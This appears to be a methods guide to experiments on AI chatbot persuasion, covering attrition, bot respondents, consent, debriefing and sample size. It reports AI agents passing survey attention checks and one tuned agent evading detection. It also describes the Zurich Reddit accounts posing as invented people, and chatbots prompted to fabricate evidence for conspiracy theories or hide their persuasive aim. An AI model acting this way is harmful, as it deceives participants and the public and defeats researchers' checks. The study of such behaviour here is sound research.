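| Stated no conspiracy belief | 1,828 | 1,499 |
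| Rated the belief below 50 | 96 | 1,403 |
| Gave no final rating | 38 | 1,365 |
| Had already taken part in the earlier wave | 75 | 1,290 |

The remaining participants were American adults on CloudResearch who named a conspiracy theory when asked and thought it at least as likely to be true as false. Compared with those who named none, they were less often Democrats (39% versus 52%), less often college graduates (55% versus 61%) and more religious, but similar in age and trust in AI. The results don't cover people who believe in a conspiracy but won't tell a researcher, and such people may well be harder to persuade.

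The wording of one question also affected who counted as a believer. Study 1 told people they could say they believed in no conspiracy theory and still continue, and 55% of those who reached the question stated no conspiracy belief. Study 2 left this out, and the figure was 20%. Study 2 also counted unclear answers as beliefs. Its sample therefore probably includes more people who believe their theory weakly, although the average rating was about the same (81, versus 82 in Study 1).

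#### Which exclusions are safe

Excluding participants based only on what happened before random assignment can't bias the comparison between arms, because those who remain are still assigned at random. It does narrow the population studied. In Study 2, every exclusion depended only on events before assignment, except the one for a missing final rating.

Study 1 assigned participants to arms before asking about their beliefs, so the belief exclusions could have worked differently between arms. This isn't a problem for six of the eight arms, where participants had seen the same questions up to that point. The other two arms asked for or summarised the belief differently, so the same person might have scored 48 in one of them and 52 in another arm. As a result, these two arms could have ended up with slightly different kinds of believers.

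Each arm's instructions appeared just before the chat, and in one arm they said that the AI would try to change the participant's mind. Anyone who closed the window at that point would presumably be among the 163 people who never reached the AI. Comparing how many people each arm lost at this step would show whether the warning drove people away.

Excluding people for what they do after the treatment is riskier. If researchers drop everyone who gives one-word replies to the tram chatbot, for example, they may remove mostly opponents of the tram.

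### When people leave before the last question

Differential attrition does the same damage without any decision by the researchers. Suppose 3% of the people assigned to the tram chatbot never give a final rating. The average for the whole group would have been

0.97 × (average of those who answered) + 0.03 × (average of those who didn't).

If 3% of a group is missing, the missing people's average could be anything from 0 to 100, so the whole group's average could fall anywhere within a 3-point range. This range is as large as many reported effects, including the 2.9-point difference between the two chatbots in the American election experiment. If the control group is also missing 3%, the range for the difference between the groups is 6 points.

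In Study 2 of the conspiracy research, 5.1% of people in the baseline conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% in the active control and 0.8% in the single-message arm. Without the participants whose first connection failed, the rates were 3.7%, 1.0% and 0.8%, so failed connections explain only part of the dropout. The control conversation had a similar format, so perhaps some people left the baseline conversation because they disliked having their belief challenged.

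When Costello and colleagues assumed that all 26 dropouts had kept their original belief, the effect of the conversation was 12.5 points instead of about 13. They call this assumption conservative, but it isn't the worst case, because the dropouts in the baseline arm might have become surer of their theory.

If the dropouts started at about 80, like everyone else, the worst case is that the 18 missing from the baseline arm would have risen to 100 and the five missing from the control arm would have fallen to 0. The effect would still be about 9.5 points. The advantage of a conversation over a single message is much less certain. It is estimated at 2.8 points, but depending on how the missing people would have responded, it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.4, before allowing for chance.

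Dropout can bias a comparison even when its rate is the same in each arm. If 5% leave each arm, but angry opponents leave one and bored supporters leave the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The best remedy is to measure the outcome for more participants, for example by paying people who quit the chat to give a final rating anyway.

### Answers produced by AI

A participant may paste a survey question into ChatGPT and copy back the reply, or an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, may complete the whole survey. Much of the dispute over how serious these problems are comes from treating them as the same problem.

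In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass for a person in online surveys. He gave the agent a new invented identity for each trial and had it answer 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the time. When he showed it versions of a well-known political science experiment, it also correctly guessed the purpose in most trials. He thinks surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed, and that samples drawn from addresses or random phone numbers are probably immune.

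Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment platform. An agent on Prolific or CloudResearch would need an account with a believable history, and the platforms track devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also object that nobody can check Westwood's results because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point about accounts is good. Westwood showed that an agent can answer convincingly, which does not establish how many agents are taking part in surveys.

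#### How common it is

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that flagged many agents and almost no people, then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Source | Responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
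|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These failure rates may count some people as AI agents, because someone at home could fail by looking up an answer or pasting text, whereas the people tested in person had a research assistant present. The samples are also small. The Prolific figure comes from 12 people and doesn't differ significantly from the in-person figure.

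A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Its detection tool had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the study recruited only participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the tool. MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, was by far the worst source in both studies.

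Participants who get help from a chatbot seem to be more common than agents. In surveys of 250 people described in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk, and no participant used an agent. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This is weaker evidence of chatbot use, since someone may copy a question to translate it.

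#### Which way it biases the effect

Random assignment spreads AI respondents evenly across the arms on average, so they don't make the groups unequal. They do become part of the average. If a share b of the sample is automated, the measured effect is

(1 − b) × (effect on people) + b × (effect on bots).

Suppose the true effect on people is 5 points and 10% of the sample are bots. If the bots give the same rating whatever the chatbot argues, the measured effect is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 points. If the treatment moves the bots' ratings by 30 points, the measured effect is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 points.

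A participant who has ChatGPT hold the conversation and then rates the tram themselves has barely read the arguments, which pulls the effect towards zero. An AI agent that guesses the hypothesis may give answers that confirm it, creating a demand effect even though no human is responding.

Bots are less likely to explain a large effect than a small one. If one in ten participants in the conspiracy experiment had been a bot whose rating fell from 80 to 0 after the treatment but did not change in the control group, bots would account for 8 of the 13 points. Even under that extreme assumption, 5 points would remain. But if 10% of a sample were bots that moved by 29 points, they could produce a 2.9-point effect even if no person had changed their mind. Researchers can check whether a few participants with very large shifts account for most of the average.

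### Defences and the people they exclude

Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "somewhat disagree", were designed to catch careless people and still do, but Westwood's results suggest that they stop few AI agents. Strict checks can also remove many real participants. In Study 1 of the conspiracy research, a harder check told people to ignore the question and select two particular news sites. About a fifth of the final sample failed it, and the researchers sensibly didn't exclude them. The number of people removed also depends on how many mistakes a rule allows. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a 2019 study of MTurk, about 20% of participants missed at least one of four checks, but only about 10% missed more than one.

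CAPTCHAs exclude few people and seem to add little. The CAPTCHA in Study 1 removed eight entrants. Zhang and colleagues used a version that scores visitors in the background. Adding it to their other four tests raised the failure rate by at most 3 percentage points on any platform.

A writing screen asks an open question early on and rejects suspicious answers. Costello and colleagues had a language model score a short answer about why the participant took surveys, telling it to mark down incoherent or apparently AI-written text. Such screens work better against lazy copying than against a careful AI agent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than guessing when an agent answered in character throughout. Clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection.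 A screen for coherence may also reject people who write poorly or in a second language.

Of the checks Zhang and colleagues tested, records of typing and pasting were best at detecting AI agents. These records flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the people tested in person. One specially built agent avoided detection, after its designer had seen all the tests and practised on them. It cost $6.23 per survey, so using it to earn the $1 paid to participants would have lost money. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) are not reassured by this expense, because the cost of running agents keeps falling and agent makers learn from every published test what to avoid.

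Xu and Malkin found that asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Someone who would have pasted an AI-generated answer may type a careless one instead.

When bots are rare, even an accurate test for them can exclude more people than bots. Suppose a test catches every bot and wrongly flags 2.4% of people. If 100 of 1,000 entrants are bots, it excludes all 100 and about 22 people. If only 10 are bots, it excludes all 10 and about 24 people, so about 70% of the excluded entrants are human. The test may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. For example, a test that hides instructions meant only for AI could exclude blind participants whose screen readers read them aloud.

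Identity checks address fraud that has little to do with AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people abroad who pose as eligible participants, and a trade in MTurk account numbers. Surveys with an open link have even less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey whose organisers expected about 60 responses. They had received 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and most of the responses appeared to be AI-generated.

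But identity checks also deter real people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry will refuse biometric checks most often. If people who refuse such checks also trust chatbots less, excluding them will change the measured effect. Sessions supervised in person or by video are even harder for an AI agent to fake, but they cost more, reach fewer people and may encourage participants to please the researcher.

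Researchers should apply whichever defences they choose before random assignment. Participants in a chat experiment type the most during the conversation itself, but excluding those who paste text there could remove different kinds of people from each arm, because an argumentative chatbot may lead more people to paste in replies than a chat about cats and dogs does.

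## Consent, deception and debriefing

People normally give informed consent before joining a study, which means they agree to take part after learning what will happen, what the risks are and that they can leave at any time. This is difficult in research on persuasion because participants who know that the tram chatbot has instructions to win them over may resist it more than an ordinary user would. But if researchers withhold this information, they expose participants to influence they never accepted.

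The usual compromise is partial disclosure. Participants learn that they will talk to an AI and that it may be wrong or one-sided, but not which side it will take. An ethics committee checks beforehand that the study needs this secrecy and that the risks are small. In the debriefing after the last question, the researchers explain what they held back and correct anything false. Participants can then withdraw their data, because they did not know until then what they were taking part in.

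People in the tram arm are more likely to feel tricked than people in the cooking arm, so more of them may withdraw. Researchers have to accept this differential attrition, but they can report the withdrawals in each arm.

Researchers need consent even when the risk is low. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that research participants provide a service, so researchers have to tell them about even small risks. She was commenting on an experiment whose participants didn't know they were taking part.

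### The secret accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. These awards gave the researchers an existing measure of persuasion.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, a model acting as judge chose one, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

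The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes both sides. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised. But they argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it, that users there ask for opposing arguments, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible".

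The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people instead of observing them, and hadn't asked first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on users. Such a test can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds, however. The experiment may also have harmed the forum itself in a way that individual consent forms wouldn't have prevented. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, warned that people may stop debating there if they suspect that the others are bots.

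Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish.

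Ethics review had not prevented any of this. According to Ho (2025), the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But in a statement carried by 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that such advice is not legally binding. The spokesperson also said the committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also alleges that the committee had approved arguments based on values and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without seeking approval again.

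The experiment also produced little scientific value. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports the main claim, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But human commenters choose which posts to answer, so this isn't a randomised comparison. Some of the "users" awarding deltas may also have been bots.

Jaidka and Ahmed later used a language model to code the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. About 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 46% referred to the identity of the user or others. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model has. Formal credentials were rare (4%). The experimenters had checked each comment for harm but evidently did not remove false life stories.

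Some of the paper's other conclusions are less well supported. The paper lists confirmation bias among the most common reasoning errors in the comments, but it ranks fifth of eight in the paper's own counts, at 24%. The claim that the bots cited authority far more than people do relies on earlier studies of the forum, not on human replies in the same threads. The released comments also don't show which of these tactics changed anyone's mind.

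### Whether telling people changes the effect

The Zurich researchers assumed that disclosure would ruin their experiment. Whether it would have depends on what they disclosed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

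The label made no difference because participants knew they had talked to an AI whether or not they were shown it (98–99% in every group). Almost everyone in the labelled group (97.8%) also remembered the label. Checking this matters because a label may have no effect simply because nobody saw it. In a German experiment with nutrition advice, described in Hedrih's (2026) *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source.

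Researchers who run chat experiments have no good reason to hide that the chatbot is an AI. But people on a forum expect to meet other people, so labeling comments as AI-written would have surprised users, who might then have ignored them.

General warnings can also reduce persuasion. In the preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models make mistakes and that someone can prompt them to persuade or to show only one side. This warning reduced the shift in political attitudes by 48% compared with no warning. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, and trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

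The 48% reduction may be less certain than it looks. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of a quarter rather than a half. The two averages weight the topics differently, so neither calculation is simply wrong, but "about half" depends on how the researchers combined their results.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more hostile message. Its 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The message reduced persuasion by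 28%. Participants who saw it also wrote more and argued back more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

In this case the warning made a truthful chatbot less effective at correcting a misconception. The warning also raises a consent problem, because Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about the same model, and at least one group was presumably misled about it.

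In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, Costello and colleagues found no clear difference when they told conspiracy believers the AI's aim. The table compares the four results. The intervals in the first and last rows are rough conversions from points.

| Experiment | What participants read | Shift without it | Shift with it | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | 13.1 of 100 | 6.3 of 100 | 52% (34 to 71) |
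| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade | 8.4 of 100 | – | 48% (37 to 60) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | 1.20 of 4 | 0.86 of 4 | 28% (16 to 40) |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to change your mind | 10.9 of 100 | 9.1 of 100 | 16% (−23 to 56) |

The last interval contains the estimates from all the other experiments, so the results may not disagree. If the difference is real, the wording could explain it, since learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal is more alarming than learning that it will disagree with you. The conspiracy believers also may not have needed a warning, because a chatbot that immediately disputes what they have written is obviously trying to persuade them. A source's bias also matters less for a checkable fact about the moon landing than for an argument about housing policy.

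A frank consent form may reduce the measured effect by up to half. An experiment that uses one measures how chatbots influence people who are on their guard, and probably understates what a covert persuader could do. Researchers can estimate the difference by randomising the form's wording, provided the least informative version still meets the ethics committee's standard.

### Whether debriefing repairs beliefs

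Partial disclosure is easier to defend if debriefing undoes the damage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the chatbot's prompt allowed it to invent evidence. The consent form stated that information in the study might not be accurate.

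| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points even among people assigned to hear arguments for it. With the other models, debunking was not consistently more persuasive than promoting. Participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them.

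In the debriefing, participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below the start.

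This is much better evidence than most studies offer, since researchers seldom measure whether a debriefing worked. But participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, when they had just learned which answer the researchers considered right. Nobody measured their beliefs again a week or a month later, when they may have remembered the vivid story and forgotten the rebuttal. Some participants may also have left more convinced than they arrived, even though the average rating ended below its starting point.

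The correction may have missed other effects too. Arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others and increased trust in AI. The researchers measured these two effects before the debriefing but not after it, so they can't tell whether the debriefing reversed them.

Requiring accuracy reduced the harm in the conversations themselves. In the third experiment, the prompt no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of that case fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop in effect came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead of for it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. Arguing against the theory worked about as well as before. These comparisons are between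 separately recruited samples, and participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, though age didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed.

A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out their context. A correction that lists false claims will mostly miss these statements, so a good debriefing also has to explain what the chatbot left out.

### A procedure for riskier studies

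Some studies may leave people misinformed, dependent on an assistant or distressed. The steps below build on the cases above, and their numbers are examples, not established standards.

1. Look for a less harmful design first. An invented city, an accuracy requirement or a mock outcome may answer the question just as well. Costello and colleagues had participants write social media posts without publishing them, so no false claims reached the public. If the study takes place in an existing community, ask its moderators as well as the ethics committee, and go back to both if the design changes.

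2. State in the consent form that participants will talk to an AI, that it may be wrong or one-sided, that the researchers will explain some things only afterwards, and who will read the conversations. Before random assignment, screen out people for whom the treatment is especially risky, such as those in a mental health crisis.

3. Test the debriefing in a pilot, and measure belief again some weeks later. Suppose the change from the first rating to the last has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 people, the 95% interval around the average change is then about 2.8 points either way. If the researchers will tolerate a lasting rise of at most 3 points, they should go ahead only if the whole interval is below 3.

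4. Write the stopping rules before the first participant arrives, and give someone outside the team the power to apply them. For one person, a mention of self-harm should end the chatbot conversation and bring in a trained human the same day. For a whole arm, the rule might be to pause if distress scores rise by more than an agreed amount over the control group's. In longer studies, researchers should also track whether people are losing sleep or seeing less of their friends, and check on them after access to the assistant ends.

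5. Debrief the people who quit. Someone who closes the window halfway through a conversation full of false claims never reaches the correction on the last page. Recruitment platforms let researchers message participants, so they can send it separately.

6. Treat transcripts as sensitive records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, employers and relatives, and removing names doesn't remove those details. Store transcripts apart from payment records, limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them. Check what the company that supplies the model keeps. Before releasing any transcripts, have a person look for passages that could identify someone, and don't infer traits such as ethnicity or politics unless participants have agreed to it.

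## Sample size and statistical analysis

An experiment with too few people can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the tram chatbot truly moves people by 3 points, but the study is so small that its standard error is 2 points. An estimate has to reach 3.9 points to be significant at the usual threshold, so every significant result in the chatbot's favour overstates the effect. Researchers can guard against both problems by calculating the sample size they need before they start.

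### How many people an experiment needs

The calculation depends on power, the probability of a significant result if the effect is as large as the researchers assume. Most aim for 80%. For two arms of equal size whose members give a rating before and after the conversation, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give a formula that works out as

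n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × (1 − r²) / d²

- n is the number of people in each arm, counting only those who give a final rating.
- 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.
- s is the standard deviation of the ratings.
- r is the correlation between people's earlier and later ratings.
- d is the smallest difference between the arms that the researchers want to detect.

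With s = 28, r = 0.8 and d = 3, this gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 784 × 0.36 / 9 ≈ 492 people per arm.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. Halving d quadruples n, because the formula divides by the square of d.

| Change to the example | People per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 492 |
| No earlier rating | 1,366 |
| r is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 1,025 |
| d is 1.5 points instead of 3 | 1,967 |
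| Significance threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 835 |

Researchers have to justify their value of r, the correlation between baseline and follow-up answers, because a guess that is too high can halve the calculated sample size. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values after longer gaps. Follow-ups in those trials came between a week and two years after the start, whereas most chat experiments repeat the question within minutes, so 0.8 is plausible on the first day. It is less plausible a month later, when the effect is also smaller. If the effect has shrunk from 3 points to 1.2 and r has fallen to 0.6, the later comparison needs about 5,460 people per arm.

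The formula also assumes that ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, only believers could take part, so the first ratings bunched at the top of the scale. In Study 1's baseline arm, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Using 15.6 for s would give a sample less than half the size that 24.6 would give.

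Asking for a rating beforehand might change the treatment effect. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varying whether people answered the question beforehand. Asking beforehand made effects slightly smaller but improved precision so much that they still recommend it for most studies. This improvement depends on the extra question not reducing the number of participants, as *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out.

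Comparing two persuasive treatments takes many more people than comparing one with a control, because both treatments work and the difference between them is small. Under the assumptions above, 91 people per arm are enough to detect a tram chatbot's 7-point advantage over a chat about cooking. If a new prompt raises the effect to 8.4 points, detecting the 1.4-point improvement takes 2,258 people per arm. In Study 2 by Costello and colleagues, for example, a single message lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the control conversation but by 2.8 points less than the full dialogue. With about 350 people in each of the two treatment arms, the study could reliably detect only differences of 4.6 points or more between them.

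### Repeated conversations and single topics

The formula counts people, and repeated conversations with one person in the same arm provide less evidence than the same number with different people. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of conversations by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between people. With four conversations each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 1,000 conversations are worth only 400 independent ones. Researchers can randomise people again before each conversation, and they can use a statistical model that gives each person a random intercept. This is an individual shift up or down, which the model treats as a draw from a wider population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized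 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also asks researchers to report ρ, to help later reviews combine the results of several studies.

Testing only one topic creates a similar problem. Suppose chatbots move attitudes by 7 points on average, but the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. A huge experiment on the tram can measure the effect for that topic almost exactly. As an estimate of the average effect across topics, its result is still uncertain by about 8 points either way, and adding participants won't reduce that. With ten randomly chosen topics, the uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points, and with 60 it falls to about 1.

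Rauchfleisch and Jungherr spread their 1,500 participants over 60 policies. They estimated that revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion on all 60, so a few odd topics are unlikely to have produced the result. But they chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive, and they acknowledge that their findings apply to issues of that kind. They also used only one model and one prompt. Researchers who make claims about "warm" or "factual" chatbots in general should write several prompts of each type and randomise among them.

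### Sorting people by what happened in the chat

Excluding people for what they do during the conversation can make a useless chatbot look persuasive. Suppose the tram chatbot has no effect. In both arms, half the people move up by 6 points on reflection and half move down by 6. Some of those who are turning against the tram find its chatbot annoying and stop early. If 40% of them do, and the researchers analyse only complete conversations, the average change per 100 people in the tram arm is

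(50 × 6 − 30 × 6) / 80 = 1.5 points,

while the average in the cooking arm is 0. Adjusting for the earlier rating doesn't remove this bias, because people left over how their opinion was changing, whatever it had been at the start.

A questionnaire given after the conversation can cause the same problem. Costello and colleagues tested whether their 2024 treatment worked better on open-minded people. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, but participants had filled in the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the chat. Giving up a conspiracy theory may have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded. The researchers found no difference in average open-mindedness between the treated and control groups, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

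Researchers should measure such traits before assignment and compare everyone by the arm they were assigned to.

### Searching through subgroups

The more subgroups researchers test, the more false findings they can expect. In Study 2, Costello and colleagues found that the conversation worked 8.3 points better on women than on men (p = 0.003). They then looked for the difference in three other experiments, including both from 2024, and found no sign of it.

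A common remedy is to make the threshold stricter when there are more tests. In the Holm correction, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, the smallest of twelve p-values must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. Costello and colleagues tested about a dozen traits, so the gender difference would have passed this correction (0.05/12 is 0.0042). The other experiments made the difference look like chance, so a surprising subgroup result needs a replication even when its p-value is low.

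The correct way to test whether a chatbot persuades women more than men is to compare its effects on the two groups directly. Researchers often infer a difference because the effect is significant for women but not for men, but the two effects may be nearly identical, with p-values on either side of the significance threshold. If each subgroup is half the sample, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a 3-point difference between men and women therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a 3-point overall effect, or nearly 2,000 per arm in the example.

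### When the difference isn't significant

A non-significant result may mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter before collecting data, then check whether the whole 90% interval is closer to zero than that. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 0.05.) In the example, if the true effect is zero, showing that it is smaller than 3 points takes about 540 people per arm, slightly more than detecting a 3-point effect.

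Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this method for their "AI-generated" label. They had set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. The label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect was small. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers about the AI's aim, the estimated change was −1.8 points, which was also not significant. Its 90% interval runs from roughly −5.4 to 1.8, so the result would be inconclusive under the same 3.7-point limit.

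Researchers have to set the equivalence limit before they see the data, because afterwards anyone can choose one wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its limits from its own data, so it claims only to rule out effects larger than those limits, not to show equivalence. The limit also has to be strict enough. A limit of 3.7 points, for example, would allow a loss of almost 30% of the persuasion that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured without a label, although their interval excludes a loss of more than about 2 points.

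### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means posting a dated plan before collecting data. The plan names the main outcome, exclusions, statistical model, subgroups and any equivalence limits. Researchers can still explore the data, but readers can tell which analyses were planned, as long as the researchers follow the plan or report where they didn't.

Costello and colleagues had to depart from their sampling plan. Fewer people than expected named a conspiracy theory in Study 1, so the researchers recruited a second wave and used the first wave's effects to set its size. Adding people after seeing results can raise the rate of false positives, since researchers may stop once they like the answer. The shortage of believers was a good reason to add people, the researchers disclosed the change, and the main finding (a 7.2-point loss without facts) is too large to depend on it. Nearly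 all their other analyses, including the one on gender, were post hoc, and they label them that way.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants recruited on Prolific and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, while a control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 on three questions, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Clustering, topic choice and causal mechanisms all matter in analysing the results.

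Whether AI outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with, so the team recruited ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 similar conversations at work. The debaters each had about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The canvassers received the topics a week ahead, earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The experts could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The preparation and pay make it hard to argue that the humans lost through lack of effort.

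AI moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). The team did not calculate statistical power beforehand but aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, as many as time, budget and the Prolific pool allowed. Attitudes had a standard deviation of 28 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the measurements before and after the conversation. Under those conditions, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 2 points, so the sample was large enough for the differences reported here.

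The number of persuaders limited precision more than the number of conversations did. The debaters' 1,030 conversations came from 56 people. If debaters' skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 56 debaters estimates the average for all such debaters to within about 1.3 points, however many conversations each one holds. For the 19 canvassers, the margin would be about 2.2 points. The analysis therefore gave each persuader a random intercept. It also gave each participant one, because many took part several times.

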